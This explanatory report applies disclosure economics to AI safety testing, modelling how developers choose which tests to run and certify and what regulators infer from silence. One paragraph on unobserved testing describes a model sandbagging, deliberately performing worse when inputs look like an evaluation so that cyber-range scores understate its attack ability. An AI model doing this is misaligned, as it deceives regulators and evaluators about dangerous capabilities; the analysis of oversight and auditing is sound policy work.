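# Paid certification of AI safety tests, and whether regulators gain by observing the testing

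## Who tests, who certifies and who decides

In paid certification of AI safety tests, the developer of an AI model tests it for dangerous abilities, pays an outside auditor to confirm the results, and shows those results to a regulator. The developer usually chooses which tests to run and which results to pass on. Economists have studied such arrangements, which they call verifiable disclosure, since the early 1980s, at first for salesmen and company managers. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, found that in their model the regulator never gains by watching the testing itself, and that a fee for certification can leave the regulator better informed.

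Suppose a developer is about to release a model that its staff suspect could break into a company's network with little human guidance. Before the release, they run a safety evaluation, which tests a model for abilities or tendencies that might cause harm.

A common test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is the cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses. The test measures whether a model can complete a chain of attack steps on its own, starting when it first gets into the network. AISI's ranges have so far lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that completes the chain might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

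A range score measures the model's raw ability. Developers also test their safeguards, for example by trying to talk the model out of its refusals. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes how testers usually assess ability first and then, if the model crosses a danger threshold, assess the safeguards and the remaining risk.

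An auditor can certify several things. The narrowest is a single result, which the auditor confirms by running the range exercise again with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum, auditors mostly repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An auditor can also certify the method, by checking whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. "Capture the flag" hacking puzzles, for example, may test real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Reviewing the test's documents can settle that, but it will miss a mistake in how the developer ran the test.

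The broadest certificate covers the developer's whole process, from choosing tests to deciding whether to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead when a riskier version is running elsewhere in the company. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor would have reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

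The regulator's role varies by industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. American public bodies do much of all three in aviation. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public bodies judge only the auditors. In the cyberattack case, the regulator does only the judging. It reads what the developer sends, forms a view of how safe the model is, and sets the conditions of release accordingly. Who pays the auditor also matters, but the basic theory assumes the auditor is honest.

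### Hard evidence and the regulator's estimate

A regulator learns little from a developer's mere statement that its model is safe, since a developer with a dangerous model could say the same. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A certified range score is hard evidence, which means the developer can withhold it but not fake it. An auditor can make evidence hard, and so can the threat of a lawsuit, as Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the distinction with a doctor. Others can check where he went to medical school, but not whether he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, if only because nobody has said what "best" means. Much of what a developer might say about its safeguards can't be checked either.

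The developer can withhold hard evidence but cannot falsify it. The regulator's estimate is therefore the average safety level it expects, given what the developer has shown and what the regulator infers from anything missing. The developer wants this estimate to be as high as possible, because the regulator eases its conditions as the estimate rises.

How the regulator should interpret silence depends on which developers stay silent, which depends on how they expect the regulator to interpret it. Economists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own and the regulator's inferences are correct on average. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), whose examples include a regulated firm facing its regulator, adds the requirement that the decision-maker respond sensibly to every possible report, even an unexpected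 one. Without it, the theory would allow an odd outcome in which the regulator ignores all evidence and developers, knowing this, send nothing informative.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose the range exercise gives the model one of four safety grades, from 1 (it can run a whole attack alone) to 4 (it is almost useless to an attacker). The regulator thinks each grade is equally likely, so its estimate is 2.5 before it hears anything. The developer can show the grade at no cost, and everyone knows that the developer has it.

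If all developers stayed silent, the regulator would keep its estimate of 2.5 for each of them, and a developer with grade 3 or 4 would do better by showing its result. Once those developers show their results, only those with grades 1 and 2 are silent, so the regulator lowers its estimate for a silent developer to 1.5. A developer with grade 2 then does better by showing its result too.

| Grades that stay silent | Estimate after silence | Grades that gain by showing |
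|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Only a developer with grade 1, the worst grade, might still withhold its result, so the regulator infers grade 1 from silence. Economists call this unravelling. The regulator knows that developer's grade whether or not the developer discloses it.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. A developer can always show its grade, so in equilibrium the regulator never estimates a developer's grade below its true value. The regulator's estimates are also right on average across all developers, so none can be too high, because there are no low estimates to offset it.

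Sellers gain no more from vague claims than from silence. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, knows how many are in it, and cannot lie about the number. If he says that it contains at least six, the buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Similarly, a developer that certifies its model as "grade 2 or better" has in effect announced grade 2. Grossman wanted to know what a law compelling disclosure would add to a law against lying, and in this setting it would add nothing.

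The argument holds only if the regulator knows what the developer knows and draws the harsh conclusion every time, which is a lot to expect. It also depends on the two assumptions made at the start, that showing the evidence is free and that everyone knows the developer has it.

### Two reasons the unravelling stops short

In a 1983 model, Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. For an AI developer, the total certification fee, γ, includes the auditor's bill, staff time, the delay to the release and any secrets exposed by the auditor's visit, all measured in the same units as the grades. Showing a result now guarantees the developer only its grade minus γ, so Milgrom's proof fails at its first step.

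When the fee γ is 0.7 and no developer has certified, the regulator again starts with an estimate of 2.5. Grade 4 is worth 3.3 after the fee, so that developer certifies, and the regulator's estimate for those who stay silent falls to 2. Grade 3 is worth 2.3 after the fee, so that developer certifies too, and the estimate falls to 1.5. Grade 2 is worth only 1.3 after the fee, which is less than 1.5, so that developer stays silent. The developer with grade 1 also stays silent, and the regulator cannot tell a merely worrying model from one that can run an attack alone.

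In another equilibrium, the regulator assumes from the outset that a silent developer has grade 1. The developer with grade 2 therefore pays the fee to avoid being taken for grade 1, which makes the regulator's assumption correct. Smith shows that where two such equilibria exist, developers of every grade do at least as well in the one with more silence.

On a continuous scale the developer certifies at or above a threshold T, which satisfies

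T − γ = the average safety level among models below T.

If safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average below the disclosure threshold T is T/2. With a fee of γ, T is therefore 2γ, and the estimated safety of a developer that stays silent is γ. Every developer below 0.2 stays silent at a fee of 0.1, and all of them do at 0.5. A higher fee thus leads to more silence when developers already hold their evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang overturn this usual result by letting the developer choose what to learn.

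*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the other assumption. It argues that managers can withhold earnings forecasts, even when releasing them would not harm the business itself, because investors may not know whether a manager has one. A manager without a forecast cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad one can pretend to have none.

In the cyberattack case, suppose that certification is again free, two developers in ten have no range result, and the other eight divide evenly among the four grades. If only the two developers with grade 1 hide their results, the regulator hears nothing from four developers, two with an average grade of 2.5 and two with grade 1, so its estimate for a silent developer is 1.75. A developer with grade 2 still prefers to show its result, while one with grade 1 gains 0.75 by hiding. If half of all developers had no result, those with grade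 2 would hide too, and the estimate would be about 2.17. Smith proves that the range of hidden grades widens as missing evidence becomes more likely, though it never reaches the average grade.

Conversely, the more evidence a regulator believes the developer has, the less credit it gives an incomplete file. Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* and connects it with the finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

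Both obstacles are plausible for AI. Certification costs money, and a regulator may doubt what evidence a developer has. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability testing as a typical part of developers' safety frameworks, so a regulator can reasonably assume that a large developer has run some test of cyber ability. The regulator would find it much harder to know whether the developer ran a particular test, such as a long exercise on a cyber range with the safeguards switched off.

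A certificate for one result proves that score but does not show whether other scores exist. Milgrom recognised this difficulty in 1981, since his result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An audit of the whole process could in principle provide that assurance, but the cheaper audits do not. At the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Auditors begin to catch the cherry-picking of favourable results only at the second level. In January 2026, their paper placed the best existing practice at the lowest level.

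### Three meanings of "unobserved"

A safety test can be unobserved in three different ways, depending on who is in the dark.

In unobserved testing, which economists call covert evidence acquisition, the regulator sees only what the developer chooses to certify and show. If the cyber developer runs the range exercise and withholds the score, the regulator has no record of the exercise. In observed testing, or overt evidence acquisition, the regulator sees which tests the developer ran, whether or not an auditor certified the results. Whitmeyer and Zhang's result about observation concerns only the difference between these two situations. The developer in their model always knows about the tests because it chose them.

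An auditor may test a model without the developer's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections in their highest level of assurance. They also want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare the model for them. This reverses the roles in the economic model, since an outsider chooses the test and the developer cannot observe it.

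Alternatively, the model may have no sign that it is being tested. This matters if the model sandbags, meaning that it performs worse on purpose when its inputs look like an evaluation. A range exercise would then understate the help that the model could give a real attacker, even if the developer reported every score honestly and the regulator watched the whole exercise. An outsider's test is a covert audit if the developer or the model does not know that it is a test. The economics of covert evidence acquisition shares the word "covert" but gives no reason to think that covert audits work or that they fail.

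## What the regulator learns when it can and cannot see the testing

Verrecchia and Dye both took the developer's evidence as given, so the developer chose only whether to disclose it. AI developers also choose what to find out. They can spend a month on cyber-range exercises or an afternoon on hacking puzzles, and they can avoid investigating a question if they expect an unwelcome answer. Whitmeyer and Zhang add this earlier choice to Verrecchia's model. Their leading example is a manager who gathers evidence about the value of an asset and reports it to investors, and the same mathematics applies to a developer that tests a model and reports to a regulator.

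### The choices and the payoffs

A model's safety is a number θ between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest. Neither the regulator nor the developer knows θ at the start, and both hold the same beliefs about it, with an average of μ. The regulator chooses an action between 0 and 1, such as how freely the developer may release the model, and loses the square of the gap between that action and θ. Its best action therefore equals its estimate of θ. The developer's payoff rises one for one with that estimate, so a rise of 0.1 is worth the same to it whether the estimate starts at 0.2 or 0.8, and whether or not the model is safe.

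The developer can design any test it likes, from a crude check to an exact measurement. Whitmeyer and Zhang describe each result by x, the average safety level of the models that would produce it. A worthless test gives x = μ every time, and a perfect one gives x = θ. The test costs

κ × the average of c(x),

where c is a convex (bowl-shaped) function that equals zero at μ. In their worked example, c(x) = (x − μ)². A test then costs more the further its results tend to lie from the starting estimate, and extra detail always adds to the bill.

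The two sides move in this order:

1. The developer chooses a test and pays for it.
2. The developer sees the result x, then either pays the fee γ for a certificate of x or stays silent.
3. The regulator sees the certificate or the silence. If testing is observed, it also sees which test the developer ran, though not a result that the developer left uncertified.
4. The regulator forms its estimate and acts on it.

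The developer ends up with the regulator's estimate, less the cost of the test, and less γ if it bought a certificate.

### Why an unobserved developer wants so little detail

Suppose that testing is unobserved and the developer is considering a test with two results good enough to certify, x = 0.625 and x = 0.875, which are equally likely. It could merge them into a single pass with x = 0.75. The fee and the average estimate would stay the same, and because the developer's payoff rises linearly with the estimate, so would its expected payoff before testing costs. The merged test is cheaper, so the developer prefers it.

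Detail about bad results is just as useless to the developer. The developer reports none of them, so the regulator makes the same estimate whichever bad result occurred. Paying for a test that distinguishes a worrying model from a very dangerous one would therefore be a waste.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that in every equilibrium the test has at most two results, a pass that the developer certifies and a fail that it withholds. The regulator would prefer a more informative test. Lichtig and Weksler (2022), in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, prove for a general class of disclosure models that the receiver does better when the sender's evidence is more informative, even though the sender can withhold it. The developer ignores this benefit because it does not raise the regulator's average estimate of safety.

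When testing is cheap enough, the test passes every model above a certain safety level and fails every model below it. At moderate costs, the developer may use a less accurate test that sometimes passes a dangerous model and fails a safe one. If testing costs too much, the developer runs no test. It then either stays silent or, in one equilibrium, pays for a certificate confirming that it has learnt nothing, because the regulator would assume that a silent developer's model has the lowest possible safety.

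### A worked example

Whitmeyer and Zhang solve the case in which safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that μ is 0.5 and the cost function is (x − ½)². This report sets κ to 0.2 and γ to 0.25, neither of which is an estimate for AI.

The developer chooses a pass mark t. Its model fails with probability t, and failing models have an average safety of t/2. Passing models average (1 + t)/2. The test costs κt(1 − t)/4, which is highest when passing and failing are equally likely. If α stands for the regulator's estimate after silence, the developer expects

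tα + (1 − t)[(1 + t)/2 − γ] − κt(1 − t)/4.

The first term is what it collects after a fail and the second what it collects after a pass, net of the fee. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the developer's best pass mark for any α:

t = (α + γ − κ/4) / (1 − κ/2).

The regulator cannot see t, but it can work out what the developer would choose. In equilibrium its estimate after silence has to be right on average, so α = t/2. Substituting this gives

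t = (4γ − κ) / (2(1 − κ)) = (1 − 0.2) / 1.6 = 0.5.

Half of all models pass, and the regulator rates each of them at 0.75. It rates a model at 0.25 if the developer stays silent. Before the regulator hears anything, its expected squared error is 0.083, the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Afterwards the error is 0.021. The example is favourable to the regulator because the pass mark is in the middle, which reduces the error as much as any pass/fail test can.

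The developer's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3625. Its average estimate is still 0.5, because it gets 0.75 half the time and 0.25 the other half. But it pays 0.0125 for the test, and it pays the fee of 0.25 half the time, which averages 0.125.

### Cheap testing is still coarse

In this model, cheaper testing, for instance through more automation by developers, does not reduce the regulator's error. With γ at 0.25, the formula for t gives 0.5 for every κ below 1, and the error stays at 0.021 however small κ becomes.

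A perfect test would have cost the developer 0.0167 at κ = 0.2, only 0.0042 more than the pass/fail test. It could have certified the exact safety level of every model above 0.5, which would have halved the regulator's error to 0.010. The developer still chooses the pass/fail test because the extra precision earns it nothing. It would make the same choice if κ, and therefore the saving, were a thousand times smaller.

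The developer is indifferent to detail about the models it certifies only when testing is completely free. There are then many equilibria. In the best one for the regulator, the developer learns everything and certifies exact results above the pass mark. In the worst, it learns only pass or fail. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the outcome of unobserved testing approaches this worst equilibrium as the cost parameter κ approaches zero. They therefore distinguish free information from information that costs very little.

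The lesson for AI testing is narrower than it may look, because the developer in the model learns about safety only to influence the regulator. A real developer also tests to fix its product, avoid lawsuits or keep its customers, and any of these would give it a use for the finer detail.

### What changes when the regulator can see the tests

Now suppose the regulator observes the testing. Any test the developer runs can spread out the regulator's estimates, but they still average 0.5 over all the possible results. Since the test and the certificate both cost something, the developer can expect at most 0.5. It can get exactly that by running no test and saying nothing, because the regulator can see that it has no bad result to hide.

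Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this is the only equilibrium when testing is observed and costs anything. The regulator learns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0.5 and its expected squared error stays at 0.083.

In this model, a regulator cannot credibly threaten an untested developer with a low estimate. It knows that the developer has learnt nothing, so it has no reason to think the AI system is worse than average, and its best action is the one that fits an average system. The model leaves out powers that would let a regulator commit to such a threat, such as a rule against releasing untested systems.

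Developers no longer all stay silent when the regulator cannot see testing. If the regulator still rated silent developers at 0.5, a developer could gain by secretly running a test with a pass mark of 0.75. Its model would pass a quarter of the time, and the developer would then buy a certificate worth 0.875, or 0.625 after the fee. The rest of the time the model would fail, and the developer would say nothing and still receive 0.5. After the cost of the test, the developer would expect about 0.522, compared with 0.5 if it did not test.

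The same test would not be worthwhile for the developer if the regulator could see it being run. When the developer reported no result, the regulator would know the model had failed and would lower its estimate to 0.375, leaving the developer with an expected 0.428. The developer benefits from the secret test only because the regulator overrates the models that failed it.

The regulator can foresee this temptation, so it will lower its estimate of a model's safety when the developer stays silent. A moderately safe model then gains more from a certificate, which gives the developer reason to lower its pass mark, and the regulator lowers its estimate again. The table shows each round of this reasoning, with the estimate after silence set at half the previous pass mark.

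| Estimate after silence | Developer's best pass mark | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.522 |
| 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.443 |
| 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.404 |
| 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| 0.25 (equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.363 |

The developer would rather get 0.5 again, but it can't, and testing is its best option. If it stopped testing and stayed silent, the regulator would assume it had failed a test and give it 0.25. If it paid to certify that it knew nothing, it would also get 0.25, which is 0.5 less the fee.

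If the regulator can observe testing, the developer can avoid this trap by proving that it did not test. Whitmeyer and Zhang call this a form of partial commitment. It fully explains their result that the regulator never does worse when testing is unobserved, and does strictly better whenever there is an equilibrium in which the unobserved developer tests. A developer in this model would want the regulator to watch, since it would gain 0.1375 from being seen not to test.

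To observe testing in this sense, the regulator has to know about every test, and to know when there were none. A regulator that attends only the tests a developer invites it to cannot rule out that others took place, so it is still partly in the position of a regulator that cannot see the testing.

### What the ranking takes for granted

Whitmeyer and Zhang's result for observed testing holds if the developer's payoff rises in a straight line with the regulator's estimate. They point out that it also holds if the payoff flattens as the estimate rises, as it would for a developer that fears a bad rating more than it values a good one. Spreading out the estimates then lowers that developer's average payoff even before counting the price of the test. The result may not hold if the payoff jumps or otherwise curves upwards. For example, if a regulator blocks any model it rates below 0.6, an untested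 developer at 0.5 is already blocked, so a bad result from observed testing cannot leave it worse off. A later section discusses *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023), which studies yes-or-no approval of this kind.

The result that observation leads to no testing also depends on the developer being free to run no tests. A law that required a particular test would remove that option.

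The result also requires that the developer start out knowing no more than the regulator. This looks doubtful for AI, because a developer's staff use a model for weeks before any formal evaluation. A decision not to test might then be a bad sign, and a regulator that saw no testing would have reason to lower its estimate of the developer.

Certificates must be honest and cover everything the developer has learnt. In the model, the developer can either withhold its result or certify x, which sums up all its evidence, so it cannot run ten tests and certify only the best. The single-score certificates common in AI do not meet this requirement.

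Whitmeyer and Zhang acknowledge this limit. They assume that the developer can neither falsify evidence nor hide part of it, and they defend this for asset managers on the ground that the law forbids both. Where hiding evidence is realistic, they write, there may be "instances in which overt evidence acquisition is superior to covert". They do not analyze such a case, but it is important for AI, because a regulator would need a record of which tests took place to notice that some of the results were missing.

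The developer in the example tests in secret only because the certification fee, γ, is neither too high nor too low, as the next section explains. But the ranking does not depend on Verrecchia's fee. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue in a supplement that the same effects appear in Dye's setting, where certification is free but a test sometimes produces no evidence.

### When tests can fail to give a result

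An earlier, independent model leads to much the same conclusion about observing the testing. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) consider a seller who picks one test from a menu before selling an asset at its expected value. Any test may produce no verifiable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim to have none, as managers can in Dye's model.

If buyers can see which test the seller took, the average price is the same for every test, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. The seller is therefore indifferent between free tests and avoids costly ones. If tests and certificates are both free, the seller could choose the most informative test on the menu, so the case against observation holds only if testing or certification costs something, however little.

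When buyers cannot see which test the seller chose, the seller chooses the one after which silence would justify the lowest price. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. Suppose buyers expect test A and pay 40 for an asset whose seller is silent, while silence after test B would justify only 30. The seller could secretly switch to B, reveal any result worth more than 30 and otherwise say nothing. If buyers knew about the switch, they would pay 30 for silence, and the seller would earn the ordinary average price. Because they don't know, they pay 40 for silence, and the seller earns more than that average. Test A therefore cannot be the equilibrium choice while B is available.

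Buyers who hear no test result can become very pessimistic. In one example, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and the test is quite noisy but fails to give a result only 2% of the time. Buyers who hear nothing put the chance that the asset is good at 19.4%. A more reliable or more informative test would lower that estimate further, and the seller would prefer such a test for that reason.

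This helps buyers less than it might seem, because DeMarzo and colleagues also find a limit on how much detail the seller wants. Only the results the seller would hide affect the price buyers will pay when it discloses nothing, so it gains nothing by separating a good result from an excellent one. A pass/fail test with the right pass mark serves the seller just as well as the full test, and the seller will choose it if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a result. The two models thus lead to the same kind of test, although they assume different costs and different reasons for silence.

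According to the paper, sellers also set the pass mark too low. A seller wants to certify any asset worth more than the price it would get without a certificate, so assets that barely pass are worth little more than those sold without one. Grouping these marginal passes with the failures would make prices more accurate. A regulator could do this by setting a minimum standard for certificates, without seeing which tests the sellers ran. When sellers face different testing costs, a higher standard also reduces the number who pay for certification.

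Sellers who can test cheaply also gain at the expense of those who can't, because when a seller reports no result, buyers can't tell whether it failed the test or found testing too expensive. A small AI developer might suffer in the same way if a regulator assumed it could afford the same tests as the largest companies and took its silence as a sign of failure.

The models predict different outcomes as testing gets cheaper. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, testing costs vary between sellers but not with the detail of the test, and nearly every seller takes a test as these costs approach zero. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, more detail always costs more, so a developer keeps buying the least detailed useful test even as testing gets cheaper. AI testing has both kinds of cost. Building a cyber range is largely a fixed expense, while longer exercises and more expert attackers raise the cost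 of each test.

Competition between senders may not make observation useful to the receiver. *Transparency in Contests with Voluntary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Jain, 2022) models two senders who gather free evidence to try to win the receiver's favour. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang's summary, the receiver is again worse off when it can see how the senders gathered their evidence. The mechanism is different because what a sender gains from a given result depends on what its rival does. Two AI companies seeking the same government contract would be closer to this case than a single developer seeking permission to release a model.

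### When payoffs jump and certificates are loose

In all of these models, the regulator gains, or at least does not lose, from being unable to watch the testing. An example in *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows that the regulator can instead do worse when it cannot watch. The paper assumes that learning is free and that there is no fee for sending a message, but it limits what the sender can prove.

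In this example, an AI model is either safe or unsafe, and the developer and the regulator both start by giving it a 25% chance of being safe. The regulator blocks the release if it puts that chance below 40%, allows a limited release from 40% up to 80%, and allows a full release at 80% or more. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the developer. The only certificate available confirms that, given the developer's evidence, the chance of safety is at least 50%.

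If the regulator can see the test, the developer designs one that produces an estimate of either 0 or 0.8. The AI model passes 31% of the time, and when it does, the regulator allows a full release. The developer's expected payoff is 0.94. Unlike the developer in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, this developer tests openly, because the regulator would block the release without a test.

When the regulator cannot see the test, it assumes the least that the certificate can mean, which is 0.5. If it still took the certificate to mean 0.8, the developer could secretly make the test easier, so that a pass meant only 0.5. The model would then pass half the time, the certificate would still be valid, and the developer's expected payoff would be 1.5. Because the regulator assumes the minimum, the developer has no reason to make a pass mean more. Passing models get an estimate of 0.5 and a limited release,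 and the developer's payoff falls to 0.5.

Both sides are worse off when the testing is secret. The regulator's expected squared error is 0.05 when it sees the test and 0.125 when it does not. Any regulator would prefer the observed test here, however it counts mistakes, because estimates of 0 and 0.8 carry more information than estimates of 0 and 0.5.

The comparison changes again when Escudé adds a stricter certificate, which confirms a chance of safety of at least 90%. The unobserved developer now aims for that certificate.

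| Certificates on offer | Testing | Possible estimates | Developer's payoff | Regulator's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Observed | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 50% | Unobserved | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 50% and 90% | Observed | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 50% and 90% | Unobserved | 0 or 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.025 |

The regulator is better off not seeing the test when the 90% certificate is on offer, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. If the regulator can see the test, the developer stops at 0.8 because that is enough for a full release. Without observation, the developer cannot prove 0.8, so it has to go to 0.9. If an auditor could certify any estimate exactly, the developer would choose 0 or 0.8 in either case, and observation would make no difference.

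The example combines a jump in the payoff with a loose certificate, and both are common in regulation. Approval is often a yes-or-no decision, and auditors tend to certify that a product meets a standard without saying by how much. When both are present, the value of observing the tests depends on where the standard lies relative to the level the regulator requires.

Escudé proves more generally that when learning is free and hidden, and the sender can prove news good enough to improve its payoff, the receiver gives every message the least favourable reading the evidence allows. That reading is correct, so the receiver learns everything the sender discovered. He links the result to the minimum principle of DeMarzo and colleagues, which covers the special case where silence is the only message the sender cannot back up.

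He also identifies the certificates that would serve the receiver best. They confirm only that the model is certainly safe, and anything less counts as unproven. A developer facing this rule would learn the full truth in secret and then reveal it, since partial evidence would help it no more than none. AI evaluations cannot provide this kind of proof, because a model that fails a cyber-range exercise may still succeed with better prompts or more time.

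## Whether the regulator gains when certification costs money

In the worked example, the regulator learned something only because the developer faced a certification fee of 0.25. If certification had been free, the developer would have run no test. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that when the regulator doesn't observe testing and testing has any cost, some positive fee leaves the regulator at least as well off as no fee, and strictly better off if the cost of testing is low enough.

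Verrecchia's model, in which the developer already knows how safe its AI system is, gives the opposite answer, that the regulator learns more when the fee is lower. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) likewise find that disclosure becomes more common as the obstacles to it shrink, in a setting where the cost of disclosure varies and only the sender knows it. They add that full disclosure can still occur when the cost is positive, for instance if extreme outcomes are fairly common.

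### Why free certificates stop the testing

Suppose certificates are free and the regulator keeps its estimate at 0.5 when the developer shows no certificate, as if no test had taken place. The developer is tempted to test in secret, as it was at a fee of 0.25, but now the temptation remains however costly testing is. Consider a slight test that costs κd² and is equally likely to move the estimate up or down by d. The developer can certify a good result and hide a bad one, so it gains d/2 on average, which exceeds the cost whenever d is small enough.

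Now suppose the developer does test, with a pass mark of 0.5, and the regulator correctly rates hidden failures at 0.25. Hiding a fail brings no advantage, because the developer could certify it for free and also receive 0.25. On average the developer receives an estimate of 0.5, but it has paid for a test. It would do better to skip the test and get a free certificate that its evidence supports an estimate of 0.5.

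With no fee, then, the regulator's estimate after silence cannot be both correct and favorable enough for the developer to leave a result uncertified. In the only equilibrium, the developer learns nothing, has its ignorance certified and never stays silent, because the regulator would assume the worst if it did. The certificate is honest, since an auditor would be confirming that nothing in the developer's file distinguishes its system from the average one.

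Without a fee, the developer does equally well by certifying a fail or hiding it, but with a fee it does better by hiding it. At γ = 0.25, the developer would get nothing by certifying a fail and 0.25 by staying silent. Testing also saves on fees, because a developer that certifies its ignorance pays every time, while one that tests pays only after a pass. In the worked example, testing halves the expected fee, saving ten times the cost of the test.

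The same reasoning shows that the developer tests when the fee γ is between κ/4 and 0.5 − κ/4, which is between 0.05 and 0.45 in the example. A test that fails only a small share t of systems saves γt in fees and costs about κt/4, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above κ/4. A test that passes only the very safest systems raises the estimate from 0.5 to nearly 1 for each system that passes. This gain is worth 0.5 − γ per pass after the fee, and testing costs about κ/4 per pass, so the test is worthwhile only if γ is below 0.5 − κ/4.

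### How much the regulator gains

With a pass mark of t, the regulator's expected squared error is (1 − 3t(1 − t))/12. If the developer already knows how safe its system is, it stays silent when that safety is below 2γ, and the error is 2γ³/3. The table gives the values of these expressions at κ = 0.2, calculated from Whitmeyer and Zhang's published formulas.

| Certification fee γ | Pass mark t | Error if the developer must choose to learn | Error if the developer already knows |
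|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no test | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.05 | no test | 0.083 | under 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 0.45 | no test | 0.083 | 0.061 |

The best fee for every κ below 1 is 0.25, which puts the pass mark in the middle. The developer certifies nearly everything at a lower fee and very little at a higher one.

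Even at the best fee, the regulator's error is twice what it would be if the developer were already informed and faced the same fee. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. They run some capability tests anyway under their safety frameworks, and for those tests a fee can only discourage them from showing the results. The argument for a fee applies to tests they would run only to persuade a regulator, and it is based on what the regulator learns, without subtracting what the developer pays.

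### What the fee is in practice, and what a subsidy would do

Compute and staff time for the developer's own first run are testing costs. The certification fee γ covers whatever an auditor needs to repeat the run, including secure access. If the developer hires an auditor at the outset to run the test and owes the same amount whatever the result, that charge is also a testing cost. It gives the developer no reason to leave a bad result uncertified, because the developer owes it even if it stays silent.

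An auditor's bill may be too small to have much effect. The model expresses the fee, γ, as a fraction of the gain from moving the regulator's estimate from 0 to 1. If that gain were worth $1 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a $1 million audit would be a fee of 0.001. Brundage and colleagues estimate about $1 million as the minimum for their second level of assurance. Even with almost free testing, the developer would set its pass mark near 0.002, and the regulator's error would stay at about 0.083. A delay that cost $100 million in sales would be a fee of 0.1, so for a large developer the delay could matter far more than the bill.

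The fee must also be large compared with the cost of testing. In the example, a perfect test costs κ/12, and the lowest fee that induces any testing is three times that. An auditor that only repeats an exercise will often spend less than the developer that built it, so delay and the exposure of secrets would have to make up the difference.

The effect of a government subsidy for certification would depend on the initial fee. Lowering the fee from 0.40 to 0.25 would cut the regulator's error from 0.056 to 0.021, but lowering it further to 0.10 would undo that gain. For an already-informed developer, every such subsidy helps.

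Subsidising the tests instead looks safer. Halving κ to 0.1 leaves the error unchanged at a fee of 0.25 and lowers it from 0.056 to 0.049 at a fee of either 0.10 or 0.40. In this example, cheaper testing never makes the regulator worse off. But a government would find it hard to pay for tests without learning which ones took place. If a developer could then prove it had run none, it would be back under observed testing, where it prefers not to test.

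### Refusing empty certificates

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a regulator cannot avoid the problem by refusing certificates that have no real test behind them, because a certificate shows the estimate but not the test. An untested system receives the same certificate as one that a thorough test found to be average. Real audit reports usually describe the test, so a real regulator could often tell when there was no real test.

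Banning only empty certificates would achieve little. The developer could run a token test, such as an afternoon of easy hacking puzzles that moves the estimate to 0.49 or 0.51, and have either result certified for free.

A stricter rule would work, under which certificates are free but the regulator recognises only those that support an estimate of at least 0.75. The developer cannot get credit for a fail, so staying silent again has some value to it. At κ = 0.2 it chooses a pass mark of 0.5, the lowest at which passing systems average 0.75. The regulator's error is 0.021, as low as with the best fee, and the developer keeps 0.4875 because it pays only for the test. These figures are also calculated from the model's formulas.

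The rule is hard for the regulator to keep. A certificate for 0.6 is honest evidence that a system is somewhat safer than average, so a regulator that wants its conditions to fit the system has good reason to use it. If developers expect the regulator to do so, they return to certifying their ignorance. A law could hold the regulator to the rule by barring auditors from issuing certificates below the standard.

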